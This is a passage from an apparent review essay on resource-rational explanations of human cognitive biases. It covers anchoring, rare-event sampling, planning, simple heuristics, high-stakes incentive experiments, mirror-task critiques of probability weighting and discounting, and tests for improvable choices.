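Lieder and his colleagues derived this bias from a trade-off between accuracy and time. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change to her estimate. She always accepts a change that makes the estimate more plausible and sometimes accepts one that makes it less plausible. After enough steps, her estimates would match her beliefs wherever she started. But each step removes roughly the same share of the remaining error, so later steps improve the estimate less and take just as long.

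Suppose a person's first guess about a bus's arrival is typically 20 minutes off, and each step of adjustment removes 10% of the remaining error. She loses 10 points for each minute of error and 5 points for each step she takes. The first step saves her 20 points and the fourteenth saves just over 5, so she should take 14 steps, which leaves an error of about 4.6 minutes in the direction of her first guess. If she loses 10 points per step instead, she should take seven steps and accept an error of about 9.6 minutes.

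She can't tell how far off she is, so the model assumes that she settles on a number of steps that is right on average. After 14 steps, 23% of the original error remains, whether that was 5 minutes or 50, so the bias should grow in proportion to the distance between the anchor and the truth. If she could tell how far off she was, she would stop whenever the error fell below 5 minutes, and the bias would be about the same for every question.

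Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the effect of costs. Participants learned a bus's usual delays and then predicted when a passenger would leave, given when he had reached the stop. They started each prediction with 100 points. In some rounds they lost 30 points for each second they took, and in some they lost 10 for each minute of error. In the first experiment, with 24 people after exclusions, participants had to find their own starting point. In the second, with 43 people, they first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a given time. Lieder and colleagues estimated what share of the distance from the starting point to the truth people covered:

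| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Own starting point, time free | 44% | 58% |
| Own starting point, time costly | 20% | 43% |
| Given starting point, time free | 30% | 44% |
| Given starting point, time costly | 25% | 32% |

Both costs had the effect that the model implies. The differences between cells are stronger evidence than the percentages themselves, because even a perfect forecaster would have seemed to adjust too little. The researchers drew each true departure time at random from the plausible ones, so nobody could know in advance on which days the bus would be very late. A perfect forecaster would therefore predict a time near the middle, which would be too early on the latest days and too late on the earliest.

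The second experiment also fits this account less well than it seems to. In the typical scenario, the two buses left 20 minutes apart, and the anchors were three minutes after each scheduled departure. If people had started from the anchors, their starting points should have been about 20 minutes apart. Lieder and colleagues estimated from the answers that the starting points were 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, only three minutes apart. People probably treated the given time as a weak hint and combined it with what they already knew about the bus. Because the experiment used only two levels of each cost, we can't tell whether people fine-tune the number of steps or just switch between a quick and a careful way of answering.

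The model also does not explain why someone starts from a random number, only why she then stops adjusting too soon. One plausible reason is that, in ordinary conversation, a person who asks whether something is more or less than 65 usually has a reason to mention 65.

### Why extreme events come to mind

A person who considers only one or two possible outcomes will usually miss a rare disaster. Five out of six games of Russian roulette end well, so most people who imagined a single game would decide to play. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, calculate that someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would need to imagine 51 games to refuse 99.99% of the time. They also suppose that a risk such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one-in-a-million chance of a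 disaster a billion times worse than anything else at stake. The same person would have to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster.

Their solution is to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen and then give each of them less weight. Outcome o should come to mind in proportion to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is its probability, u(o) is how good it is, and ū is how good the person's past outcomes have been on average. Each imagined outcome then gets a weight of 1/|u(o) − ū|, which partly corrects the bias.

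For example, suppose someone is offered a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of winning $5, which loses $5.05 on average. If ū is zero and she values money in proportion to its amount, the loss scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the win scores 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the loss comes to mind 67% of the time. Her weighted estimate is negative whenever most of the outcomes she imagines are losses. If she imagines five outcomes, she turns the gamble down 79% of the time. If she imagined outcomes at their true rates, she would turn it down only 5% of the time, because she would rarely think of the loss. If the prize were $15, the gamble would be worth taking. The loss would then come to mind only 40% of the time, so she would usually accept.

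This helps her choose but distorts her sense of how common things are. If she judges frequency by how easily examples come to mind, the 1% loss will seem much more common than it is. Lieder reports that people overestimated the frequency of events more when they rated them as more extreme, as his model predicted, and that the model also accounts for a dozen other findings about memory and choice. In his model the distortion depends on the outcome, whereas under efficient coding a noisy code for probabilities would distort a 5% chance in the same way whatever it was a chance of.

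Lieder and colleagues choose the sampling rule that makes the estimate vary least, but their formulas for this are accurate only when the number of samples is large, and the rule is supposed to help people who can consider only a few. If the woman imagines five outcomes, there is a 13% chance that all five are losses, and she will then value the gamble at −$1,000. Her average squared error is much larger than if she had imagined outcomes at their true rates, and it stays larger until she imagines about 20. With few samples, the rule helps her decide whether to accept the gamble, but it would sometimes lead her to pay hundreds of dollars to avoid an average loss of $5.

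She also cannot imagine outcomes she has never met or heard about. People who learn the odds by trying each option a few times often act as if rare events mattered *less* than they should, partly because a small sample may contain none.

### How far to look ahead

Someone who plans ten moves ahead with two options at each move has 1,024 sequences to consider. A common way to study how people cope is to make their planning visible. In the task that Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) used in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, participants see a map of locations with hidden rewards and penalties. They can pay a fee to reveal what is at any location, and then choose a route and collect whatever is on it. The score for a strategy is

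E[total reward] − λ × E[number of locations inspected]

where λ is the fee. To find the best strategy, researchers treat thinking itself as a game. The position in this game is what the planner believes about the map, and her moves are to inspect a location or to stop. She should inspect a location if the expected improvement in her route is worth more than the fee, and set off when no inspection is.

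Suppose a person must choose between two routes, each with a near and a far location. Each near location hides a gain or loss of $20 with equal chances, each far one a gain or loss of $2, and inspecting a location costs $1.50. If she inspects the near location on one route, she takes that route if she finds a gain and the other route if she finds a loss. This inspection is worth $10 on average, so she should do it. Inspecting a far location is worth at most $1, so she should never do it. An observer who saw her ignore the far locations would think she can plan only one step ahead.

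If the large amounts are at the end instead, the best strategy is to inspect the final destinations first and ignore the first step. The same person should therefore look only at the next step in one environment and work backwards from the goal in another. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) found that people do adapt their strategy to the environment roughly as they should, and that no single fixed heuristic describes their behavior. But people also departed systematically from the best strategy.

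People can also save effort by leaving things out of the problem before they plan. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. The researchers scored every simplified version of a maze by how good a route it would lead to, minus the number of obstacles it contained. The obstacles in the best-scoring versions were mostly the ones people later said they had been aware of. In a second experiment, some obstacles were far from the best route but affected which route was best. People tended to remember these too, so they weren't just remembering whatever they passed.

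How people find the best simplification remains a puzzle, since they seem to need a plan before they can know which obstacles matter for it. Ho and colleagues leave that question open. Lieder's answer for strategies in general is that people learn from experience. In his experiments, people who began by thinking too little or too much learned to adjust in the right direction.

If people are still learning, their present strategy may not be the best they can run. Consul and colleagues found that people did better on plans of up to eight steps after watching demonstrations of a strategy that a computer had discovered. The participants' brains could already run that strategy, so it was among those the formula ranks, but they hadn't found it by themselves. Looking ahead too little can also hurt performance. In a farm simulation that Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Toward a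 normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, planners that looked only one step ahead scored 0.07 on average, but 0.70 when they had a well-chosen intermediate goal.

### When ignoring information improves predictions

Each explanation so far assumes that thinking is costly. Gigerenzer and Brighton's argument for heuristics would still apply if it were free. It starts from the ways a prediction rule can go wrong when someone has to learn it from a limited sample:

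expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

A rule's bias is how far its average prediction would be from the truth if a learner fitted it to many different samples. Its variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody can predict. A flexible rule usually has low bias but high variance, because it fits the chance features of whichever sample the learner has. A rigid rule may make the same error every time but hardly be affected by those chance features.

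Suppose an investor is splitting her money between two funds. One will return more over the long run, typically by about 1 percentage point a year, but she doesn't know which. In any single year, the difference between them varies around that gap with a standard deviation of 15 points. If she treats the funds as equal, her squared error about the gap is typically 1, however much data she has. If she instead estimates the gap from the average difference in past returns, her estimate is right on average but has a variance of 15² divided by the number of years of data.

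| Years of data | Treat the funds as equal | Trust the past average | Best blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 22.5 | 0.96 |
| 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

An investor needs 225 years of data before using the past average does as well as ignoring the past. If she trusts an average from ten years, she will mostly be responding to chance.

Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal found the same thing on a larger scale in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). They tested 14 models that estimate the best portfolio from past returns, and across seven datasets none consistently beat equal division out of sample. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they calculated that the standard model would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. Investors commonly estimate these models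 from five or ten years of data.

Take The Best can do better for the same reason. To decide which of two cities is larger, a linear model gives every clue a weight and adds them up. Suppose the true weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is greater than the sum of the later ones, so the later clues can never outweigh the first one that separates the cities. Someone who uses Take The Best will then make the same choices as someone who knows all the weights, so the heuristic adds no bias. If the weights are 4, 3 and 3, the two weaker clues together can outweigh the strongest, and someone who stops at the first clue that separates the cities will sometimes choose wrongly. Even then, she may do better than someone who has to estimate all the weights from a few dozen cities.

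In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the rules in 20 real environments, with questions such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. On the data used to fit the rules, linear regression was right 77% of the time and Take The Best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and Take The Best to 71%, although Take The Best used about a third as many clues as regression. Tallying, which counts the clues for each option and weights them equally, scored 69% on new data.

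These results show that simple rules can beat a standard model on new data, but they don't show that ignoring information is ever the best policy. In the table above, the best blend gives the past average a little weight, which grows with the number of years, and it beats both other rules in every row. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved a general version of this in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). They varied the strength of a person's prior beliefs about the clues. With no prior, Bayesian inference gives ordinary regression. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the result becomes tallying or Take The Best, depending on the kind of prior. In all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength did best.

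They attribute the success of heuristics to built-in assumptions that are roughly true, such as that clues point in the expected direction. This weakens the claim that less information is better, but strengthens the argument that heuristics are worthwhile because thinking takes time and effort. With ten years of data, the best blend reduces the investor's error by only 4% compared with equal division. If working out the blend takes an afternoon, equal division is the better strategy, partly because it takes less thought.

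Marcel Binz, Samuel Gershman and colleagues (2022) combined the two arguments in *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference*. They trained a model on many choice problems, so that it learned how to learn in each kind of environment, and limited how complex its solutions could be. The resulting rules resembled known heuristics. Given the clues' order of importance, the model learned to decide by a single clue. Given only the direction in which each clue pointed, it learned to weight them all equally, and given neither, it learned to combine them with different weights. People's choices in their experiments broadly matched these predictions.

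Recent work extends the idea from using a strategy to learning one. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, asked people to learn melodies, recall them and guess how they continued. Their model limits how much a person can store and how long she can search for a pattern, but lets her reuse a pattern she has learned, such as "go up three notes", with little effort in later melodies. This model matched people's errors and guesses better than models that stored each melody as repeated fragments. The study is about memory rather than decisions, but it suggests that the effort a strategy takes depends on what a person learned earlier and in what order, so two people with the same mental capacity may have different best heuristics.

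### More data, new surroundings, higher stakes

The argument from variance weakens as data accumulates. An investor will never have 900 years of returns for two funds, but an online shop may collect as much data in an hour. An equal-weights rule then adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing variance. People also have plenty of data about some things, such as the way home from work, and in those cases variance is no reason to ignore what they know.

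Cost-based arguments don't have this problem, but they are more sensitive to changes in the environment. A person who has learned how many steps of adjustment suit a typical question will adjust too little when her first guess is unusually far off. Take The Best depends on the order of the clues, which can become outdated. In 2008 a software billionaire's money helped a football club from Hoffenheim, a village of a few thousand people, reach Germany's top division, and someone who trusted the football clue above all others would have thought the village larger than most cities. Equal division can't become outdated in this way because it doesn't rely on estimates. Lieder's evidence suggests that people adapt, since they came to use Take The Best more where it worked well and less where it didn't. But this took practice and feedback, which are rare for choices such as buying a house.

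Higher stakes justify more thought. Suppose one item at the recycling plant might be a battery that could start a fire, and getting it right matters 100 times as much as usual. If the woman's time is worth the same as before, she should recall 27 similar items instead of one, which would make her right 69% of the time, almost the 70% she could achieve with unlimited thought. So the best strategy for the whole day's work can be a poor one for the battery, unless she notices that the battery is different.

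People seem to think harder when more is at stake. In a common experiment, one of two options pays off 70% of the time, and people choose it about 70% of the time, although always choosing it would pay more. This is how they would choose if they based each choice on one sample. Vul and colleagues used the choices people made in 25 such studies to estimate how many samples people had taken. The number rose with the amount people could gain by choosing better, with a correlation of 0.61. Those amounts differed only by cents, though, and the studies varied in many other ways.

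There is also evidence that people sometimes think for too long. When they judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and earn more for being both quick and accurate, they tend to collect more evidence than would maximise their earnings. The value of time explains why a sensible person might stop early, but it can't justify continuing after the point where stopping would earn more.

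## How can an optimal response be told from a mistake?

A researcher who sees a person's behavior before choosing his assumptions about her speed and how much she minds errors can make almost any amount of thinking look optimal. Suppose he watches the woman at the recycling plant recall five similar items before each decision. If dropping an item takes 10 units of time, recalling one would earn her the most, so she seems to think too much. But dropping an item may take her longer than he assumed, and recalling five is best for any time between 55 and 81 units. Or she may mind a wrongly sorted item as much as she values a correctly sorted one, in which case recalling five is best even at 10 units.

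Explanations of the other biases leave researchers similar freedom. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may doubt that the $110 will come. Someone who treats a 5% chance as 13% may encode probabilities noisily and have a prior that makes 13% her best guess. A researcher who can also choose a person's goals can make any behavior look optimal by giving whatever she did a value of 1 and everything else a value of 0.

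### What would count against optimality?

When *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Lieder and Griffiths's article on resource rationality in 2020, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus objected in a commentary that if anything can count as a constraint, "the claim is meaningless", since the brain's architecture constrains everything the brain does. They also listed failures that no sensible trade-off seems to explain. Parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and hundreds of people have died taking selfies. People who learn memory tricks, such as imagining the items on a list along a familiar route, can remember far more than usual, so people ordinarily remember less than their brains are capable of.

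The philosopher Matteo Colombo asked what would count as an error on this view. Nobody can work out the best strategy for every situation, so a person may need a rule of thumb for choosing strategies. If that rule sometimes gives her a poor one, she may still have been sensible to use it. Colombo argued that researchers can't call such a lapse an error until they specify how close to optimal is close enough. The psychologist Cvetomir Dimov thought the main difficulty was measuring people's mental limits. Every experiment reflects several mental processes at once, so the limits of any one are hard to measure, and many resource-rational models make little use of such measurements.

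Lieder and Griffiths replied that a successful model shows that the assumption of optimality was useful, not that people are rational. They also said that a few disasters can't refute a strategy, because a strategy only has to do well on average over the situations a person meets. That is a fair answer to the parachutist example. Their suggestion that memory may suit the problems of our evolutionary past, such as navigation and social life, is less convincing, because nobody can measure how often our ancestors faced each problem or how much a lapse harmed them.

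Lieder and Griffiths answered the objection that researchers can freely invent constraints by saying that researchers must ground each constraint in evidence or test it. They also agreed with Dimov that a researcher can assume optimality and infer the constraints from behaviour. Both approaches are reasonable, but the same data cannot be used both to infer a constraint and to test optimality. A researcher who infers the woman's dropping time from her five memories needs another observation to find out whether she is optimal. Lieder and Griffiths also conceded that researchers may tend to publish the analyses that work and leave the failures unpublished, so a long list of successful models is weaker evidence than it looks.

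The researcher could get another observation by timing the woman with a stopwatch. Suppose dropping an item does take 10 units, the plant pays her only for right answers, and after weeks of practice she still recalls five items. She then gets 20% fewer right answers per hour than she would by recalling one. She can clearly recall just one, since that is the first step of recalling five. This would refute the claim that she is using the best strategy available to her. The researcher could also change the dropping time or the pay, after writing down how many memories the model implies she should recall in each case. If she doesn't change how many she recalls, or changes it in the wrong direction, the model is wrong about why she recalls five.

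### A month's income for the right answer

People who accept a bias to save effort should be less biased when accuracy is worth more. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The ordinary bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), and the large one was 13,000 shillings ($130), more than the typical participant earned in a month.

The researchers chose biases that produce wrong answers, so that the results could not simply reflect taste. One task tested whether people take base rates into account. Suppose 1% of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer, and a test comes out positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will test positive, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. People usually give a much higher figure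 because they neglect how rare the disease is. The other tasks were an anchoring question, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule, and the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short questions whose obvious answers are wrong. The base-rate question and the card puzzle each came in an abstract and a more intuitive version, making six tasks in all.

Each student did a task testing for one bias without a bonus, then a task testing for a different bias with either the ordinary or the large bonus, which the researchers assigned at random. Students took about as long with the ordinary bonus as with none. With the large bonus they took 40% longer, but their error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%. In five of the six tasks, the researchers found no significant difference in error rates between the two bonuses, and they could rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage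 points, depending on the task. Only scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test rose reliably, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Beforehand, 68 economists and students of experimental economics predicted that performance would improve by about 25% with each increase in pay.

It was reasonable for students to spend the extra time. Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point was worth 130 shillings, about a third of a day's income, so even a small chance of improvement would justify a few more minutes. But within each level of pay, students who took longer did hardly any better, which is evidence against the idea that people know how to solve these problems and just don't make the effort. Enke and colleagues suggest that most of the tasks require the right way of looking at the problem, which students can't find just by trying harder, whereas the Cognitive Reflection Test mainly requires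 them to distrust their first answer.

A defender of resource rationality could reply that these students can't apply Bayes' rule, so the best strategy available to them was still poor. That may be true, but then the constraint would be what the students knew, and a prediction about time and effort would have turned out wrong.

The anchoring result is harder to reconcile with the model in which people anchor because they stop adjusting early. In the bus experiment by Lieder and his colleagues, people adjusted further when errors were penalised more heavily, whereas a hundredfold rise in pay made no reliable difference in Nairobi. One possible reason is that the bus participants had just learned the usual delays, so further adjustment took them towards something they knew. Someone with only a vague idea of the answer may gain little by adjusting for longer. If so, anchoring has more than one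 cause, and stopping early explains it only when people know more than their first guess reflects.

### The sum without the wait

Researchers can raise pay to test whether effort matters, but this doesn't show whether a bias has anything to do with time or risk. To test that, they use mirror tasks, which keep the arithmetic of a delayed or risky payment but remove the delay or risk, so the right answer is known.

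In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) gave 500 people two versions of the same choices. In one, people chose between a delayed payment, such as $50 in 12 months, and a list of smaller amounts available sooner. In the other, the payment was $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time, and paid immediately, so it was worth 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64 to anyone, however impatient.

People's answers followed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in both versions. In the mirror task, they undervalued amounts that shrank a few times and overvalued amounts that shrank many times, although the amounts shrank by 4% at every step. People who made larger errors in the mirror task also tended to discount more hyperbolically in the real choices (correlation 0.34). Enke and colleagues note that this is among the strongest known predictors of such choices, though it leaves most of the differences between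 people unexplained.

A simple pull towards the middle of the list is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the list runs from $2 to $50 and a person's answer always lands halfway between the right one and the midpoint, $26:

| | True value | Her answer | Rate per step that her answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 shrunk once | $48 | $37 | 26% |
| $50 shrunk 48 times | $7.05 | $16.50 | 2.3% |

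A person who can't do the sum in her head and hedges toward a safe-looking answer looks very impatient about the short "delay" and patient about the long one, even though the payment arrives today in both cases. Sozou's unknown hazard implies a curve of the same shape, so the shape alone can't be evidence for hazards. Nor can it be evidence for the poor foresight that Gabaix and Laibson describe, because it appears even when there is nothing to foresee.

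The mirrors don't rule out either explanation. People who struggle with the arithmetic may also doubt that they will get their money in a year's time, and their answers to the delayed version would then reflect both. The mirrors also don't rule out a special pull of the present. Economists often measure this pull with a number β, which multiplies the value of every reward that isn't immediate, so a β of 1 means no special pull. Enke and colleagues estimated a β of 0.85 from the mirrors, where it can only reflect errors. But they found that errors don't distort an alternative method, in which the researcher moves both payments into the future by the same amount and checks whether people become more patient. Researchers who want to measure temptation should therefore compare a wait that starts today with one that starts later, rather than infer it from the shape of a single curve.

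### One box or a hundred

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) had used the same idea for risk. Oprea described a gamble as a set of 100 boxes, for instance 90 that contain $25 and 10 that contain nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In the mirror version, it opens all 100 and pays the average, which is $22.50 for certain. Each person valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of sure amounts, and Oprea randomised which set came first.

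With lotteries, people showed the usual pattern for gains and the reverse for losses. They did the same with the mirrors, to about the same degree, although the mirrors involved no probabilities to distort. People who made larger errors with the mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payoff. Oprea concluded that much of what researchers call probability weighting is a mistake people make when a value is hard to work out. He noted in a footnote that a mistake in his sense might still be optimal once the effort of avoiding it is counted. The mirror results are therefore evidence that complexity leads people to misvalue things, but not that people respond badly to the complexity.

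Uri Simonsohn, Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu doubted that the participants had understood the mirrors, and Simonsohn described their critique on the blog Data Colada. Before the main task, Oprea had asked people four multiple-choice questions about each kind of payment, and 75% of them got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median person valued the mirrors correctly but still overvalued small chances in the lotteries.

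The critics reported other signs of confusion. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave at least one incoherent answer, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Confused answers also produce the famous pattern, even without any psychological bias. Someone who picks at random from a list between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a prospect worth $2.50, because most of the list is above it, and undervalue one worth $22.50.

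In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea showed that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among the people who answered every question correctly, the mean value of the mirrors still departs from the right answer in the usual direction, and errors in mirrors are still correlated with departures in lotteries. He also argued that a single wrong answer didn't mean someone was still confused when the real task began, because the questions were there to teach people, who saw which answers were wrong and made fewer errors as they went on.

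Both sides have their arithmetic right. If six people out of ten value a mirror at its true worth of $2.50 and the other four say $10, the median is $2.50 because most of them made no error, and the mean is $5.50 because the errors all lean one way. Oprea reports that, in both mirrors and lotteries, about three-quarters of the departures from expected value lean the way prospect theory predicts. But a person who answered at random on a list from $0 to $25 would lean that way about four times in five, averaged over the chances he used (10%, 25%, 75% and 90%), so the pattern is weak evidence for any particular mental shortcut.

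The median matters more for whether probability weighting is *only* a mistake of this kind. If people who can value 10% of $25 correctly still pay too much for a 10% chance of $25, something other than bad arithmetic is affecting them. Wu's later experiment, in which people chose between two options, supports this. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Random answers can't explain that, because they would push every result towards 50%. But only about half of the participants took the 10% lottery, so some of the preference for unlikely gains in earlier experiments may come from the lists. Simonsohn accepts that careless answers can look like probability weighting and that researchers have given this too little attention. He and Oprea disagree about how much of it there was in past studies.

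### Improvable choices

The dispute over mirrors is about whether people chose badly, which Oprea's footnote shows could mean two things. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes improvable choices from mistakes. A choice is improvable if a planner with the same information and goals but perfect optimisation would choose differently. Every mistake is improvable, but an improvable choice isn't a mistake if the effort saved by the shortcut behind it outweighed the loss from choosing less well.

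The investor who splits her money equally has made an improvable choice, since the best blend would do slightly better, but she hasn't made a mistake if finding it isn't worth the work. The woman who pays too much for a 5% chance because her sense of it is noisy has also made an improvable choice, because the planner would multiply the prize by its probability. The bicycle seller who has good reason to doubt her second buyer did not make an improvable choice, because the planner would have the same reason to doubt him.

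Bernheim and colleagues ask which choices a policymaker can treat as evidence of what people value. They say a choice can go wrong because a person misunderstands her options or their consequences, pursues the wrong goals, or fails to pick the option that best serves her goals. They think nobody can prove that a person's goals are wrong. If someone knows everything about the health risks of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact will show that she is wrong. Researchers should therefore look for misunderstanding and failures to optimise.

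One diagnostic checks understanding by asking people to describe the options. In another, researchers ask people how confident they are and treat low confidence as a warning sign. The remaining diagnostic, pattern matching, follows the logic of mirror tasks. If a pattern also appears where it is plainly an error, it counts as an error in the original setting too. Because researchers can combine several tests, Bernheim and colleagues worry less about missing an error than about a false alarm, which would discard a choice that reflects what someone wants.

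Researchers compared the diagnostics in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, each of 999 people made 20 choices between bags of coloured tickets. Typically they chose between a sure amount and a bag in which some tickets paid $30 and the rest nothing. The sure amount was $1 more or $1 less than the bag's average payoff, equally often, so someone who cared only about the average would take it half the time. In other choices the researchers multiplied both chances of winning by 0.2 to look for the common ratio effect, which Saito linked to preference reversals. People who show this effect take the safer option less often once both chances are small. Each choice also had a risk-free version, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount and people had to work out that amount from a formula such as 0.8 × $30.

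To check understanding, the researchers had people fill in a table of the chance and the payment for each colour of ticket. They also asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after every choice. The results were:

| Group of choices | Took the sure amount | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| Risky, table wrong | 67% | 8 points |
| Risky, confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
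| Risky, confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Risky, choices made before any tables | 76% | 17 points |
| Risk-free twins, before any tables | 64% | 14 points |

If we trust the confidence ratings, people err when they don't avoid risk, because the usual patterns disappear among choices people were unsure about. If we trust pattern matching instead, they err when they do avoid it, because they made nearly the same choices in the risk-free twins, where those choices meant giving up money. The tables suggest that neither pattern comes from misreading the options, because people who read them correctly showed both patterns more strongly.

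### Why the diagnostics disagree

Each diagnostic has a weakness, and the risk-free twins made it possible to measure the weakness of the tables. When people filled in a risk-free table correctly, they picked the larger payment 97% of the time, compared with 65% when they made an error. But a quarter of all the wrong choices came from people who had written down both payments correctly and then picked the smaller one. They tended to avoid the option that needed a calculation, perhaps because they didn't trust their own sums. A table can't reveal that kind of doubt, and real gambles leave room for many more such hidden failures.

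Low confidence turned out not to mean "I may have chosen badly". In another experiment, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 people eight possible reasons for being unsure and asked them to rate how well each fitted. Four of the reasons imply that the person thinks she could have chosen better, for instance because she used a mental shortcut or didn't fully understand the options. The other four, such as the options being almost equally good, don't imply this. The researchers illustrated each reason with a man called Chris choosing between two social events.

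For the risky choices, people gave their highest rating to a reason from the first group in only 22% of cases, and to one of the others in 87%. The figures overlap because people could rate two reasons equally. In half of the cases, the top reason was that the gamble they had picked might not pay off. That explains why people were more confident when they chose the sure amount, as someone who takes $25 for certain has no payoff to be unsure about. In the risk-free tasks, by contrast, 52% of top reasons implied that the choice could have been better. A more precise confidence question that Benjamin Enke and others had used earlier gave much the same result for risky choices.

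Pattern matching has a different weakness, because people sometimes mistake the risk-free mirror task for a gamble. In 12% of the risk-free tasks, the tables people filled in showed that they thought a bag could pay different amounts. In those tasks they took the sure-looking option 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the other risk-free tasks, they took that option 53% of the time and the effect was 4 points. When people had to fill in the table before choosing, their errors in the risk-free tasks fell from 24% to 11% and both patterns shrank by about half or more, while their risky choices hardly changed.

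The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,200 people and a design close to Oprea's, in which the payer draws either one ticket or all of them. When an on-screen reminder said that a task involved no risk, both patterns almost disappeared in the mirror tasks. People who had answered every comprehension question correctly took the sure-looking option in 49% of the mirror tasks, about as often as a perfect calculator would, but in 81% of the real gambles. Oprea had suggested that people who miss such questions are generally inattentive and take the same shortcuts in both kinds of task. If so, attentive people should have shown weaker patterns in the gambles too, but theirs were slightly stronger. In the main experiment, errors in the practice questions predicted later confusion between mirrors and gambles, even though the researchers had corrected those errors.

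In one of the experiments, 82% of people said they had made calculations for the risk-free tasks, compared with 48% for the gambles. This is good evidence that most people who avoid small gambles don't do so because they tried to work out the average payoff and got it wrong.

The tests can remove a choice from the evidence about what people value. But as Bernheim and colleagues stress, a choice that survives them isn't necessarily the one a person would make on reflection. The tests hardly affect the explanation from noisy coding. If the noise is in a person's sense of how much a 5% chance should matter, it will distort her choices between gambles but disappear from the mirrors as soon as she multiplies. An accurate answer in the mirror would then show that she can do the calculation, but not that she did anything like it when she faced the gamble. Bernheim and colleagues also studied only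 risky choices, so we can't assume that confidence and mirrors fail in the same way for choices about delay.

### Which test for which pattern?

The tests differ in what they can reveal about each of the three biases:

| Test | Steep early discounting | Probability weighting | Ignoring information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes | Bias should shrink if people can foresee better by thinking harder, but not if they distrust the promise | Should shrink if attention limits precision, but not if the brain's code is fixed | Should shrink if the rule saves effort, but not if it guards against small samples |
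| Use a mirror | Reveals trouble with the arithmetic, but not distrust | Reveals trouble with the arithmetic, but not a poor feel for a 5% chance | Adds little, since many of the questions already have a known answer |
| Check understanding | Can reveal how likely people think payment is | Can reveal whether people know the stated chance | Can reveal whether people know the clues they ignore |
| Ask how sure people are | Mixes doubt about the choice with doubt about the future | Mixes doubt about the choice with doubt about the gamble | More useful, since people who get simple sums wrong tend to be less sure |

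For discounting, the most informative test of the hazard explanation is still to change the hazard, as Kidd and her colleagues did with the unreliable adult. Asking people how likely they think a payment is to arrive, as Gabaix and Laibson suggest, would also help, but researchers would then have to find out whether people had grounds for their answers. A person who has seen many promises broken can reasonably expect a researcher to break one too, even if that researcher always pays. A planner with only her information would make the same choice, so her choice isn't improvable, even though it loses her money.

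The confidence ratings in Enke and Graeber's earlier work on delay should be interpreted with the same care. Unsure participants discounted more hyperbolically, but they may not have found the choice difficult. A person may be unsure what $50 in a year is worth to her because she can't tell whether she will need the money then, rather than because she finds it hard to work out. The list of eight reasons would help to separate these two sources of uncertainty. The experiments in which Enke and Graeber added a maths problem don't have this weakness.

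To test whether probability weighting is a mistake, a researcher can print the average payoff next to each gamble. People who overpaid for long shots because they couldn't combine the numbers should then stop, while people who like long shots should continue. Bernheim and colleagues warn, though, that people may take the printed number as a hint about what the experimenter wants, so a change in their choices doesn't prove they had been making an error. People who don't change may have already worked out the average. The test is more persuasive if people keep making the new choice later, without the number on the screen.

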